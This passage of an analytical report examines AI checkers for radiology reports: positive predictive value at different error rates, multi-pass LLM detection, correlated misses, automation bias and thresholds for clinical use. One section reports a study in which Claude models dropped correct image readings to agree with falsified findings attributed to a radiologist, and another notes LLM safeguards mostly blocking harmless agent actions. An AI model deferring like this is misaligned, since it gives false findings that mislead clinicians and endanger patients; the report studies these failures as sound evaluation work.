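Here d is prevalence, s is sensitivity and p is specificity. The numerator is the share of all reports that are wrong and flagged. The denominator adds the share that are correct but flagged.

Suppose a checker with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity reads 1,000 reports, 1% of which contain an error. It flags 9 of the 10 faulty reports and 99 of the 990 correct ones, so only about 8% of its flags are right (9 of 108). If half of the reports contain an error, the same checker flags 450 faulty reports and 50 correct ones, so 90% of its flags are right.

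Many published tests resemble the second case. Exactly half the reports in each of Sun and colleagues' collections contained errors, and half of Cheng and colleagues' pairs were inconsistent. An even split is efficient for measuring sensitivity and specificity, but the positive predictive value from such a test is a poor estimate of the value in everyday use.

When errors are rare, positive predictive value depends far more on specificity than on sensitivity. In the 1% example, raising sensitivity from 90% to 100% increases the positive predictive value only from 8% to 9%, while raising specificity from 90% to 99% increases it to 48%.

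The formula can also be used to compare published checkers at the same prevalence. *RadCLARE* (Pan, Lou and colleagues, 2025) tested one of them, a Chinese-language checker, on 1,000 reports from a Wuhan hospital. The checker found 437 of 506 errors and wrongly flagged 58 reports. The last three columns of the table are calculated from each checker's published results.

| Checker | Sensitivity | Correct reports wrongly flagged | Flags that are right if 50% of reports are wrong | If 4.6% are wrong | If 1% are wrong |
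|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RadCLARE (Pan and colleagues) | 86% | 12% | 88% | 26% | 7% |
| Small PET/CT model (Warr and colleagues) | 95% | 5.8% | 94% | 44% | 14% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (Zhou and colleagues) | 83% | 3% | 97% | 57% | 22% |
| Qwen3 (Wang and colleagues) | 99% | 0.5% | Over 99% | 90% | 67% |

All four look good on a test where half the reports contain errors, but when only 1% do, a flag from the best is nearly ten times as likely to be correct as one from the worst. Small tests also make these estimates imprecise. DeepSeek-R1's 3% false-positive rate comes from three false flags in Zhou and colleagues' 100 correct reports, so its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 8%. At 1% prevalence, its positive predictive value could then be anywhere from about 10% to 45%.

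### Results on unaltered reports

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) ran the largest early test on ordinary reports, described in *Large-Scale Validation of the Feasibility of GPT-4 as a Proofreading Tool*. They first inserted errors into head CT reports, and GPT-4 detected 84% of the interpretive errors and 89% of the factual ones. The human readers in the study caught between 33% and 69% of the factual errors.

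GPT-4 then read 10,000 unaltered head CT reports that physicians had considered free of errors. It found 96 real errors, but its positive predictive value was only 5%, or 6% according to the group's later papers. Depending on which figure is used, GPT-4 raised between 15 and 19 false alarms for every real error and wrongly flagged roughly 15% to 18% of the correct reports. The researchers judged 14% of the false alarms potentially useful.

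A prompt with worked examples raised the value to 0.12, but the team ran it only on reports that GPT-4 had wrongly flagged. They therefore did not test whether the new prompt would miss errors that the old one had found.

### Separating detection from verification

Some of the same researchers then tried to reduce the false alarms by splitting the job into three passes. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-Pass Large Language Model Framework for Precise and Efficient Radiology Report*, give the full prompts:

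1. **Extractor.** A small, cheap model, gpt-4.1-nano, keeps only the findings and the impression, and merges in any later additions. This removes dates, headers and patient history that a checker might mistake for contradictions.
2. **Detector.** The reasoning model o3 looks for clinically significant errors that show without the images, such as two statements that directly conflict.
3. **Verifier.** In a separate session, o3 receives the report and the suspected error. It confirms the error only if it is so obvious that every trained radiologist would agree. A difference of opinion about what belongs in the impression does not count.

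The detector can flag errors liberally because a strict verifier is meant to filter out the false alarms. A single prompt has to balance catching errors against avoiding false alarms, and in the head CT study, changing the prompt mostly improved one and worsened the other.

The team tested three versions on 1,000 unaltered reports, 250 each from X-ray, ultrasound, CT and MRI. Kim and colleagues published the final results in 2026:

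| Version | Flagged reports | Real errors | Positive predictive value | Model cost per 1,000 reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single prompt | 191 (192 in the abstract) | 12 | 0.063 | $9.72 |
| Extractor, then a single prompt | 164 | 13 | 0.079 | $6.85 |
| Extractor, detector and verifier | 88 | 14 | 0.159 | $5.57 |

The three-pass version cost less than the single prompt because the extractor shortened the text the expensive model had to read. But the models cost very little compared with the radiologists who review the flags. At the researchers' estimate of $4.74 a minute, and one minute per flag, reviewing the 88 reports flagged by the three-pass version costs about $417. That is roughly $30 for each real error found, compared with about $77 for the single prompt.

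Some of the errors were worth finding. One report placed a calcified vessel in the right side of a newborn's brain in the findings but in the left side in the impression. Another recorded fluid around both lungs in the findings but no fluid in the impression.

It is unclear how much the verifier contributed. According to the cost figures, it received 88 suspected errors, the same as the number of flagged reports that reached the human reviewers. The numbers also match in the two smaller test sets, at 15 and 19. If the cost figures include every suspected error, the verifier rejected nothing, and the improvement came from giving the detector its own prompt. But the figures may include only the errors that the verifier confirmed, in which case the true model cost was higher than $5.57.

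The 0.159 figure is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.09 to 0.25, and it fell to 0.081 when the smaller o4-mini replaced o3. But the researchers regard 0.159 as a lower bound because the reviewers counted typing mistakes as false alarms, along with anything they would have needed the images to confirm.

In a review of 30 of the remaining false alarms, o3 had flagged acceptable wording in favor of another term in 16 cases. In another 13, it had flagged contradictions that the text did not support. An extractor cannot remove either kind, because both arise from how the model interprets the medicine.

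### Emergency reports with many more errors

Shen, Wu and colleagues found a much higher positive predictive value, 56.5%, in *Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model* (2026). They ran DeepSeek-R1, with six example reports in its prompt, on 800 real emergency reports from a hospital in Guangzhou. It flagged 207 reports, and two senior radiologists confirmed an error in 117 of them.

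Errors were far more common here than in the American reports. The 117 confirmed cases alone make up 14.6% of the reports, and DeepSeek-R1 presumably missed others. The paper calls the reports "verified" in one place and "unverified" in another. If a senior radiologist had not yet reviewed them, that would help explain the high rate.

With the same prompt, 54 of DeepSeek-R1's 59 flags (91.5%) had been correct on a test in which half the reports contained inserted errors. If all five false flags were on correct reports, the formula predicts that about 60% of flags would be correct at a prevalence of 14.6%. Lower prevalence therefore explains most of the drop to 56.5%, and there is little reason to think the model performed worse on real reports.

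Shen and colleagues considered 17 of the 90 false alarms potentially beneficial. In seven of these, DeepSeek-R1 had flagged an impression that left out something relevant from the findings, such as a compressed nerve root. Another team might well have counted those seven as real errors.

### Why the Kunming value is 0.90

Qwen3's positive predictive value of 0.90 in Wang and colleagues' Kunming study looks high compared with these results. One reason is that 4.6% of the Kunming reports contained an error, several times the rate at which GPT-4 and o3 found errors in the American reports.

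Specificity made a bigger difference. The Kunming results imply that Qwen3 wrongly flagged only about 0.5% of correct reports, while o3 with a single prompt flagged about 18%. If o3 had been run on reports with Kunming's error rate and found 90% of the errors, only about 19% of its flags would have been correct. Even if only 1% of reports contained errors, Qwen3 would flag about 10 faulty reports and 5 correct ones in every 1,000, so about two thirds of its flags would be correct.

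But specificity depends on what counts as an error, and the Kunming study defined errors more broadly. A flag on a typing mistake counted as correct at Kunming but as a false alarm in the three-pass study. The Kunming team also counted any finding missing from the impression as an error, whereas o3's verifier had instructions to ignore such omissions. A broader definition raises both prevalence and specificity because it reclassifies some false alarms as real errors.

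Wang and colleagues did not grade the errors by severity. In the Wenzhou study by Zhou and colleagues, 56% of the errors in the main test set were clinically significant. If the share were the same at Kunming, only about half of Qwen3's flags would identify a clinically significant error.

### What happens when the generator improves

None of these values carries over directly to AI drafts, because error rates vary widely between generators. In the Seoul comparison, serious misses ranged from 5% of reports for the best generator to 43% for the worst, so a checker's flags would be much more likely to be correct on the worst generator's drafts.

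If 20% of drafts need a change, roughly the rate for MAIRA-X, the earlier checker with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity raises 180 correct flags and 80 false ones per 1,000 drafts, so 69% of its flags are correct. If it looks only for critical errors, which MAIRA-X makes in 4.6% of drafts, it raises 41 correct flags and 95 false ones, so 30% are correct. With a future generator that makes critical errors in 1% of drafts, only 8% of the flags would be correct.

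As the generator improves, the checker raises about as many false alarms but finds fewer real errors to justify the time radiologists spend reviewing its flags. If a hospital upgraded its generator without changing the checker, radiologists might trust the checker less, even though the drafts would be safer overall and an unflagged draft would be less likely to contain an error.

This calculation assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same, but both could change. A better generator will probably stop making the obvious mistakes first. The remaining errors would then be harder to detect, and the positive predictive value would fall even faster. But it might also write more consistently and trigger fewer false alarms.

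RadFlag, which compares repeated drafts from the same generator, was right in 73% of its flags on MedVersa's drafts, where unsupported sentences were common. In MAIRA-X's drafts, only 2.6% of sentences needed a change. If RadFlag found 28% of those and wrongly flagged 5% of the acceptable sentences, the limit its developers aimed for, only about 13% of its flags would be right.

For a specialised checker, d in the formula is the share of drafts with the kind of error it is designed to detect. If 4.6% of drafts have a critical error and a fifth of those errors show in the text, the prevalence for a text checker is about 0.9%. There will also be fewer errors to find if the checker runs after the radiologist has edited the draft, unless the edits introduce many new ones.

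### Do radiologists start ignoring the flags?

Alert fatigue is the tendency to dismiss warnings without reading them after seeing too many false ones. Kim and colleagues warn about it in their three-pass study, drawing on experience with other clinical software such as sepsis predictors and drug-interaction alerts. Those systems also tend to have low positive predictive values, because a missed emergency is much worse than a false alarm.

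Little direct evidence shows how false alarms from report checkers affect radiologists. None of the studies above measured whether radiologists dismissed more flags, or missed more correct flags, as false alarms accumulated.

The closest thing to such evidence comes from RadCLARE's use at the Wuhan hospital. From July 2023, the software checked each report on submission and showed a pop-up if it detected a possible error. The error rate in finalised reports was 4.19% in the year before and 0.85% in the following 16 months. In a survey of 46 radiologists, 44 were satisfied with the system and 42 said it reduced stress. These results suggest that radiologists did not routinely ignore the pop-ups.

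There is reason for caution, though, because nearly all the errors were spelling mistakes, which are quick to confirm and fix and which AI drafts are unlikely to contain. Side errors also fell, from 0.06% of reports to 0.02%, but they were already rare. The study also had no comparison hospital.

Pan and colleagues do not explain how they counted errors in more than 1.4 million reports. If they used RadCLARE, the count would leave out every error it cannot detect, and the rate would fall whenever radiologists changed the text enough to clear the pop-up. RadCLARE would also have flagged only 4.19% of all reports before the pop-ups began, and so a far smaller share of correct reports than the 12% in its test. That might be why so few radiologists complained.

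Shen and colleagues argue that false alarms matter less if a radiologist can dismiss them quickly. This is reasonable when the alarm is about a contradiction between two sentences, which the radiologist can check at a glance. A false alarm about a missed nodule takes longer to reject, because the radiologist has to search the image for it.

### Showing fewer flags, or the most important ones first

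A checker could limit its flags to errors that might affect the patient's care. In Zhou and colleagues' study, DeepSeek-R1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro seemed able to do this, at least for text errors, which they sorted into clinically significant and not significant with F1 scores of 0.90 to 0.93. These scores don't show how the models would grade their own false alarms, and a model that flags a nonexistent contradiction about a pneumothorax may well call it significant. The head CT study, however, concluded that GPT-4 had limited ability to prioritise clinically significant findings.

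Wang and colleagues propose sorting flags by error type. Factual errors, such as a wrong side or unit, would trigger an automatic alert, while contradictions and omissions from the impression would appear as prompts for the radiologist to review. This matches Qwen3's reliability, since its labels were always right for the category that includes wrong units, but only 83% of the time for omissions and 75% for contradictions. It matches the importance of the errors less well, because a misnumbered line in the impression would trigger an alert, while a contradiction such as denying a pneumothorax in the impression would produce only a prompt.

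A better ranking would combine the chance that a flag is right with the harm that could result if the radiologist ignored it. A flag with a 15% chance of revealing a missed pneumothorax deserves more attention than one that is certain to be right about a typo. To rank flags this way, a hospital would need to measure how often each type of flag is right on its own draft reports, and measure again whenever it changed the model that generates them.

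Requiring two models to agree also reduces the number of flags. When Sun and colleagues did this, the two models jointly flagged only about 1% of ordinary reports. However, any error that only one model detects goes unflagged.

A hospital could also use the checker only on the types of report where errors are most common, but that might not reduce the share of false alarms. Before RadCLARE, the Wuhan hospital's error rate was 7.57% for MRI reports and 1.72% for X-ray reports. In the three-pass study, however, only 12% of flags on MRI reports were right, compared with 20% on X-ray reports, perhaps because longer and more complex reports give a model more to misread. Those percentages are based on only 25 MRI flags and 10 X-ray flags, so a hospital would have to test this on its own reports.

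Timing alerts well can help with false alarms without removing any flags. Kim and colleagues suggest near-immediate alerts for emergency and intensive care patients, alerts before discharge for other inpatients, and batched alerts before the next appointment for outpatients. They also recommend showing the reason for each flag beside the doubtful text. In their own interface, reviewers could accept or reject each flag with one click, and their choices also provide a record of how often each kind of flag is right.

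## Whether generator, checker and radiologist miss the same errors

The usual argument for layered checking is that the generator gets most of the report right, the checker finds most of the generator's mistakes, and the radiologist finds most of the rest before signing. On this argument, a checker that misses 20% of the errors may still be good enough. If the radiologist also misses 20%, multiplying the two rates gives an estimate of only 4% that get past both.

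The multiplication works only if the misses are independent, meaning that the radiologist is no more likely to miss an error that the checker missed than one it caught. If the checker misses a share a of the errors and the radiologist misses a share b, the general formula is:

share missed by both = ab + r√(a(1 − a)b(1 − b))

Here r is the correlation between their misses. It is 0 when the misses are independent and, if the miss rates a and b are equal, 1 when both miss exactly the same errors. If a and b are 20% and r is 0.5, the share of errors that both miss is 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16, or 12%, three times the 4% expected if the misses were independent.

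The table keeps both miss rates at 20% and changes only the correlation. The last column assumes 46 critical errors in 1,000 drafts, roughly the rate for MAIRA-X.

| Correlation | Errors both miss | Share of the checker's misses that the radiologist also misses | Critical errors left, of 46 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 20% | 1.8 |
| 0.25 | 8% | 40% | 3.7 |
| 0.5 | 12% | 60% | 5.5 |
| 1 | 20% | 100% | 9.2 |

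If the errors of two layers have a correlation of 1, the second layer adds nothing. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a joint statement from five radiology societies, warns that recent studies question whether a human reader and an AI tool will catch each other's mistakes.

### Some errors are hard for everyone

The checker's and the radiologist's misses can be correlated even if neither influences the other. Suppose a quarter of the errors are hard to see, and each misses 65% of the hard ones and 5% of the easy ones. Each then misses 20% of all errors, but both miss about 11%, because the same hard errors tend to get past both. The nodules smaller than a centimetre and the small pockets of air that the Dutch radiologists missed are probably hard errors.

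Overall miss rates do not measure how much the misses overlap. *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation*, a 2026 systematic review, includes a chest X-ray study in which raters found omissions in 18.5% of their ratings of AI reports and 17.8% of their ratings of radiologists' reports. The AI and the radiologists could have missed the same findings or completely different ones.

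Even studies that compare AI and radiologists on the same scans can obscure how often both miss the same finding. *AI complements radiologists to help improve brain aneurysm detection* (O'Sullivan, 2026) describes a study in which AI found 84.6% of the aneurysms, including 55 that the radiologists had missed, and radiologists found 71.8%. These figures are consistent with a total of 195 aneurysms, of which AI found 165 and the radiologists 140. If that is the total, AI and the radiologists never missed the same aneurysm.

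A likelier explanation is that the count left out any aneurysm that both had missed. If the misses were independent, the 110 aneurysms that both found would imply about 15 more that both missed. If the misses were positively correlated, the number would be higher.

A separate reference standard avoids this problem, as CT did for the X-ray reports in Seoul. AIRead missed 71 of the 112 nodules or masses there, and the hospital's radiologists missed 89. From those totals alone, the number missed by both could be anywhere from 48 to 71. To narrow the range, researchers would have to record whether AIRead, the radiologists or both missed each nodule or mass.

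### When the checker shares the generator's blind spots

Every error in a draft is one the generator failed to avoid, so a checker that tends to miss the same kinds of errors will have lower sensitivity on that generator's drafts. Tests that use inserted errors, or drafts from a different generator, may not reveal this. A checker could catch 90% of inserted errors but far fewer of the errors made by the generator it is paired with.

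Shared training data is one possible reason a generator and a checker miss the same errors. If both learned from reports that seldom mention mild spinal fractures, the generator will tend to leave such fractures out and the checker will tend to miss the omission. Training both models on labels from the same software, such as CheXbert, can have the same effect because both can learn the software's mistakes.

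A shared image encoder is harder to work around because the language model receives the encoder's numbers, not the X-ray. If a thin rim of air around the lung produces almost the same numbers as healthy lung, no language model that relies on those numbers can reliably tell the two apart, so switching to another company's language model would not fix the problem.

Results from the CT report editor built by Wang, Chen and colleagues fit this account. Models from two different companies scored almost the same when they relied on the same image model's answers. Similar averages do not prove that the two models made the same mistakes, but any false answer from the image model was likely to cause errors in both.

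A language model may also be lenient towards its own writing. *Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows* (Eminovic, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) reports a simulation from the Charité hospital in Berlin in which six AI agents wrote radiology documentation from text records in 1,638 episodes. The agents made at least one high-severity error in 19.4% of episodes with only basic permission checks, 16.7% with fixed rules added, and 13.2% with rules and a language-model checker, Gemma 4 31B. Of the actions that the safeguards blocked, 64% were harmless with rules alone and 68% with the checker added. The researchers also tried a stronger checker, Claude Sonnet 5.5, on two of the agents. One of these was Gemma itself, so for that agent the switch replaced an identical checker with one from another model family. Across the two agents, Sonnet blocked 135 actions, compared with 240 for Gemma,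 and 28% of its blocks were justified, compared with 32% for Gemma. There was no detectable further reduction in errors.

### A checker can defer to the draft

A checker usually receives the draft together with the image, so the draft can influence how it reads the image. Roy, Rashid and Mia (2026), in *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings*, tested a similar situation with four Claude models and 20 yes-or-no questions about radiology images:

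1. The model answered from the image alone.
2. It then received a false finding that contradicted the correct answer. The finding came either from an image-analysis tool that the model could call or in a sentence attributed to a radiologist.
3. The model answered again.

The researchers counted only cases in which the first answer was correct. Claude Opus 5 abandoned its correct answer in 1 of 13 cases when the false finding came from the tool and in 10 of 13 when it came from the supposed radiologist. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so more than 80% of the time with either source.

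The models' explanations were little help in spotting the change. In one case, Opus 5 first described the diaphragm as normally curved. After receiving the false remark, it reported that the curve had disappeared, "in agreement with the reviewing radiologist".

The test was small, and it cannot show that the word "radiologist" caused the difference, because the two findings also reached the model differently. The radiologist's sentence was part of the user's message, whereas the model saw the tool's finding only if it called the tool. A checker receives a draft in much the same way as the radiologist's sentence, so the draft might have a similar effect, and a prompt that describes it as a radiologist's report might add to that effect.

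Telling the models to verify automated findings against the image helped somewhat. When the false finding came from the tool, Haiku 4.5 abandoned 50% of its answers, down from 83%. It might be more reliable to have the checker record its own reading before it sees the draft, then have a conventional program compare the two. Asking the model to read the image first would not be enough on its own, because the models in this test had done that and still changed their answers.

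### What a wrong suggestion does to a radiologist

Radiologists also defer to wrong suggestions, a tendency known as automation bias. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) ran the best-known experiment, which *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews in detail. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested category, supposedly from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

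Inexperienced readers chose the right category for 79.7% of mammograms when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For moderately experienced readers, the figures were 81.3% and 24.8%. Very experienced readers were less affected, but their accuracy still fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

These figures do not show how large the effect would be in a hospital. The researchers made up the suggestions, no patient's care depended on the answers, and 30% of the suggestions in the main part of the test were wrong, far more than a hospital would accept. The effect could be smaller in practice because mistakes could harm patients. It could also be larger because radiologists have less reason to doubt a system that is almost always right.

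In another experiment that Sánchez reviews, the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether researchers attributed it to an AI system or to a human expert. Training may not prevent this. In a randomised trial, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI still reasoned less accurately when a language model gave them wrong suggestions. Everyone had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether it helped.

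A radiologist can also interpret the image correctly and still accept the wrong conclusion. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* describes a simulation in which residents saw false estimates of breast cancer risk. In 19.4% of the cases where they chose the correct BI-RADS category, they changed management to match the false estimate. The reverse, a wrong category with the right management, occurred in only 4.3% of evaluations. In an AI-drafted report, this kind of error could leave a wrong recommendation below correct findings. A text checker might catch that mismatch just before the radiologist signs.

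### Editing drafts that contain errors

Editing a draft differs from choosing a category because the radiologist has to read the whole text and decide what to keep. In *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting* (Acosta, Dogra and colleagues, 2024), one radiologist and two residents reported on 20 chest CT scans. Each reader started half of the reports from a normal template and half from a draft that GPT-4 had written using the original radiologist's findings. The researchers had GPT-4 insert one to three errors into half of the drafts.

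The median time per report fell from 573 to 435 seconds with drafts. The reduction ranged from 322 seconds for one reader to 25 for another, whose mean time rose because a few reports took much longer.

An independent radiologist found an average of 0.27 clinically significant errors per finished report that began as a draft and 0.38 per report that began as a template, a difference that could be due to chance. The study does not include a count of the inserted errors that survived, but the 30 reports that began as drafts contained about eight significant errors in all. If about 15 of those drafts had inserted errors, there were between 15 and 45 to catch, and at most about eight survived as significant errors. Some of the eight may have been the readers' own mistakes.

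The readers therefore seem to have removed many of the errors, a more encouraging result than that of the mammography experiment. But their screen highlighted every abnormal finding in the draft, right or wrong, which would have drawn attention to an invented nodule but not to an omitted one. The results do not separate these two kinds of error, and three readers are too few to estimate how a typical radiologist would perform. Four of the seven researchers also worked part-time for a radiology AI company.

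Evidence from everyday practice covers far more reports but measures errors less closely. Researchers at Northwestern University gave radiologists AI drafts during routine work. Across 23,960 X-rays, the drafts reduced average reporting time from 189.2 to 159.8 seconds, according to Physics World. Radiologists later added corrections to 17 reports written with drafts and 16 written without. Morton reports in *AI model saves time in live radiology clinical practice setting* that the researchers found no decrease in clinical accuracy.

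These corrections cover only mistakes that somebody noticed, as do the addenda that researchers used to count left-right errors. They would omit the errors that matter most for layered checking, such as a nodule that both the generator and the radiologist miss.

The same university later tested drafts for CT. In *Generative AI-assisted CT reads cut reporting time*, Carey writes that reporting efficiency rose by nearly a quarter across 52,230 examinations. Radiologists could choose whether to use each draft. If they preferred drafts that already looked right, or used them mainly for simple scans, some of the gain would come from that choice.

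### Evidence that AI help improves accuracy

Other studies found that AI drafts made reports more accurate as well as faster to produce. In one, five radiologists interpreted 758 chest X-rays with and without AI drafts. The drafts reduced reading time from 34.2 to 19.8 seconds and improved scores for report quality, according to Health Imaging's *Generative AI increases efficiency, quality of radiology reports*. AuntMinnie's *Generative AI model validated in chest x-ray study* reports gains in sensitivity, including from 84.3% to 90.8% for widened mediastinums and from 77.7% to 87.4% for pleural lesions.

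Aidoc reported similar benefits for First Read, which is still investigational. It released preliminary results from more than 20,000 CT and chest X-ray cases at the end of November 2026, as Imaging Technology News reported in December. Independent specialists graded the finished reports on a scale adapted from RADPEER, without knowing which radiologists had used First Read. The discrepancies in the table are those the reviewers considered likely to matter clinically.

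| Examination | Reviewer agreed, without First Read | Reviewer agreed, with First Read | Discrepancies without | Discrepancies with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CT | 94.5% | 97.0% | 4.4% | 2.4% |
| Chest X-ray | 93.9% | 96.2% | 4.8% | 3.3% |

That is 20 fewer reports with an important discrepancy for every 1,000 CT reports. Blinding the reviewers was a good choice, since knowing that AI helped with a report might change how they judge it. How much of the improvement can be attributed to First Read depends on whether the two groups of cases were alike, which random assignment would make likely. If radiologists used First Read more often on easier scans, or if better radiologists used it more, the rates could differ even if the drafts had no effect.

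AI drafts could reduce errors overall even if radiologists had a strong automation bias. Suppose 5% of CT drafts contain an important error, and radiologists miss half of those errors but introduce none of their own. The final error rate would be 2.5%, close to the 2.4% with First Read and well below the 4.4% without it. Patients would be better off on average, but radiologists would be a weak safeguard against errors in the drafts. To measure how often radiologists miss these errors, researchers would have to report errors in the final reports separately for correct and incorrect drafts.

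The largest trial in Sánchez's review, MASAI, randomly assigned 105,934 women in Sweden's breast screening program to AI-supported reading or to the standard method, in which two radiologists read each mammogram. AI-supported screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the standard method, with 44% less reading work.

MASAI also tracked cancers diagnosed between screening rounds, which include cancers that both the AI and the radiologist missed. Most studies of AI assistance cannot count these shared misses. The rate of cancers diagnosed between rounds was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 with standard reading, so AI support did not increase it. However, the AI marked suspicious areas and did not write reports, so the result may not apply to checking a draft for omissions.

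### When nothing is flagged

A checker that flags no errors may make a radiologist less careful. The closest evidence again comes from breast screening. Sánchez describes a study in which ten readers from Britain's National Health Service interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI missed, their median sensitivity was 71% without AI and 39% with it.

The readers' miss rate on those cancers rose from 29% to 61%. Difficulty alone cannot explain the rise, because the same readers looked at the same cancers. A hospital could choose a checker from a completely different model family and still get correlated misses if radiologists search less carefully where the checker flags nothing.

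The study was small and deliberately included more AI errors than readers would normally meet, so the size of the drop is uncertain. It also concerned missing marks on an image. An unflagged draft contains fluent text that reads as though someone had already examined the image, which could make the effect stronger. A direct test would give radiologists the same faulty drafts, with either a checker that flags nothing or no checker, and count the errors left in the signed reports.

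Research on older software that marked suspicious areas on mammograms suggests that its effect depends on the reader. Roy and colleagues cite an analysis in which the software raised sensitivity by 1.6 percentage points among the readers who were worst at telling cancers from normal tissue and lowered it by 14.5 points among the six who were best. An average over all readers could hide such a loss, and relying on a checker may harm the performance of a hospital's strongest radiologists the most.

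Radiologists could record their own impression of the image before they see the draft or any flags. This would make their reading more independent, but would use up some of the time that drafting is supposed to save.

Radiologists' unaided skill might also decline. Sánchez reviews a study of 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland. Before their centres introduced AI, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of colonoscopies. In the three months afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they performed without AI. The study compared two periods without randomisation, so a change in the patients could explain some of the drop. If radiologists' skills declined similarly, more errors would get past both the checker and the radiologist, even if the checker stayed the same.

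## What performance would justify clinical use

A checker's own accuracy does not settle whether a hospital should use it, because the radiologist may miss the same errors. "Clinical-grade" has no agreed meaning either. People use it in at least four senses:

- **As good as a radiologist at the same task:** the checker finds as many errors as radiologists do when both receive the same material.
- **A final report no worse than today's:** signed reports contain no more critical errors than before the hospital introduced AI drafts.
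- **A fixed ceiling:** critical errors stay below a set rate, such as 1% of reports, whatever radiologists achieve on their own.
- **Authorised by a regulator:** a government agency allows the company to sell the product for a stated purpose.

A checker can meet one of these standards and fail another. Suppose that 46 of every 1,000 drafts contain a critical error, the rate for MAIRA-X, and that a fifth of those errors can be detected from the text alone. A text checker with 99% sensitivity would equal or beat radiologists at proofreading. But even if someone corrected everything it flagged, 37 drafts per 1,000 would still contain a critical error, compared with 30 per 1,000 of the radiologists' original reports. An image checker that led to the correction of only 40% of critical errors would be less thorough than a careful radiologist, but it would lower the rate to 28 per 1,000, which is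 better than the radiologists' rate but still far above a 1% ceiling (10 per 1,000).

Whether AI drafts are "no worse than today" also depends on how large an increase in errors a hospital will tolerate. Sharma and colleagues present their results as evidence that MAIRA-X is ready for use as a drafting tool, but its critical error rate was 1.6 percentage points higher than that of the radiologists' original reports, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.36 to 2.85 points. An increase of 2.85 points would nearly double the radiologists' rate. A hospital could still call the drafts no worse if it tolerated three extra points, but not if it tolerated only one.

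Acceptability ratings are an even looser standard. According to AuntMinnie's *Radiologists deem AI x-ray reports clinically acceptable*, seven thoracic radiologists found reports by the Korean model KARA-CXR about as acceptable as radiologists' reports. But a reader can accept a report that needs a quick fix, so a high rating doesn't show that critical errors are rare.

### The bar depends on what the checker does

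| Role | When the checker is wrong | What a test has to show |
|---|---|---|
| Silent audit of signed reports | Quality staff waste time on a false flag, and a missed error stays where it was | The share of errors it finds, so that the hospital can estimate its real error rate |
| Prompt to the radiologist before signing | A false flag costs time, and an unflagged error may get less attention | Fewer critical errors in signed reports than with the draft alone |
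| Automatic correction | A true statement may become false without anyone noticing | Far more repairs than damage, for each type of error |
| Release without human review | The error goes straight to the treating doctor | A critical error rate below a fixed ceiling |

ChestEye Quality raised 151 flags for each confirmed omission. That rate is tolerable in an audit where someone can dismiss each flag in seconds, but it would probably make the flags useless as prompts to a busy radiologist.

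Release without review already exists in one narrow form. According to *Imaging AI Tools Now Triage 14 Conditions and File Reports* (Blake, 2026), the company Vara received European certification in September 2026 for software that reports normal breast screening examinations without a radiologist looking at them directly. The certificate applies in 32 countries. Restricting release to normal examinations simplifies the problem because the main danger is then a missed cancer, and the software can pass doubtful cases to a person.

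### Counting the critical errors that remain

For every role except the silent audit, the most important measure is the share of final reports with a critical error. Sensitivity alone is not enough, because a radiologist may dismiss a checker's correct flag for an omitted nodule, leaving the patient no better off.

Starting from 46 faulty drafts per 1,000, and treating each as having one critical error, the targets work out as follows:

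| Target for final reports | Faulty reports left per 1,000 | Critical errors to remove, net |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0%, the radiologists' own rate | 30 | 35% |
| 1% ceiling | 10 | 78% |
| 0.1% ceiling | 1 | 98% |

"Net" means after subtracting the errors that the corrections add, which can determine whether an automatic system reaches the 1% ceiling. If the system fixes 95% of the errors it detects and adds none, it needs a sensitivity of 82% to reach the ceiling. If it adds errors to 0.5% of correct drafts, it needs 93%. If it adds errors to 1% of them, it can't reach the ceiling even with perfect detection.

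If a radiologist reviews the drafts and corrects half of the critical errors without help, 23 remain per 1,000, which is already below 3.0% without a checker. To reach 1%, the checker has to lead to the correction of 13 of those 23, or 57% of the errors that the radiologist would otherwise leave in. Even much higher sensitivity across all errors might not be enough if the radiologist would have found most of the same errors anyway. A fair test therefore compares drafts plus checker with drafts alone, as well as with reports written without AI.

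Radiologists disagree about which errors are critical, so this measure depends on opinion. By the senior panel's count in the MAIRA-X study, 3.1% of AI reports and 1.2% of originals had critical errors, so matching the originals would require removing 61% of critical errors, not 35%. This disagreement is a good reason to set the panel and its voting rule before the study starts, but a weaker reason to use measures that are easier to agree on, such as word overlap, which barely measure harm.

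### Using unaltered drafts

Performance should be measured on errors that occur naturally in drafts from the generator the hospital will use. Deliberately inserted errors and radiologists' mistakes are poor substitutes.

Real errors are slow to collect, and the generator may be out of date by the time developers have enough. Inserted errors are useful in development, and perhaps for testing a checker on errors too rare to collect. To collect real errors faster for the decision to put a checker into use, a hospital could keep a fixed set of images for which a panel has already agreed on the findings, using CT or later examinations where they exist. When the vendor releases a new generator, the hospital can run it on the same images, and the readers only have to compare the new text with the agreed findings. Neither the generator's vendor nor the checker's vendor could have access to those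 images for training.

### A floor for each type of error

A system can meet an overall target and still have a dangerous weakness. If 20 of the 46 critical errors are omitted findings, a system that corrected the other 26 errors and 10 of the omissions would reach the 78% target, but half of the omitted findings would still be missing.

The required improvement can also differ by finding. The MAIRA-X study's results imply roughly 8 critical pneumothorax errors per 1,000 AI reports and 2 per 1,000 original radiologist reports. To match the radiologists, the AI would need about 75% fewer critical errors on pneumothorax, compared with 35% fewer overall.

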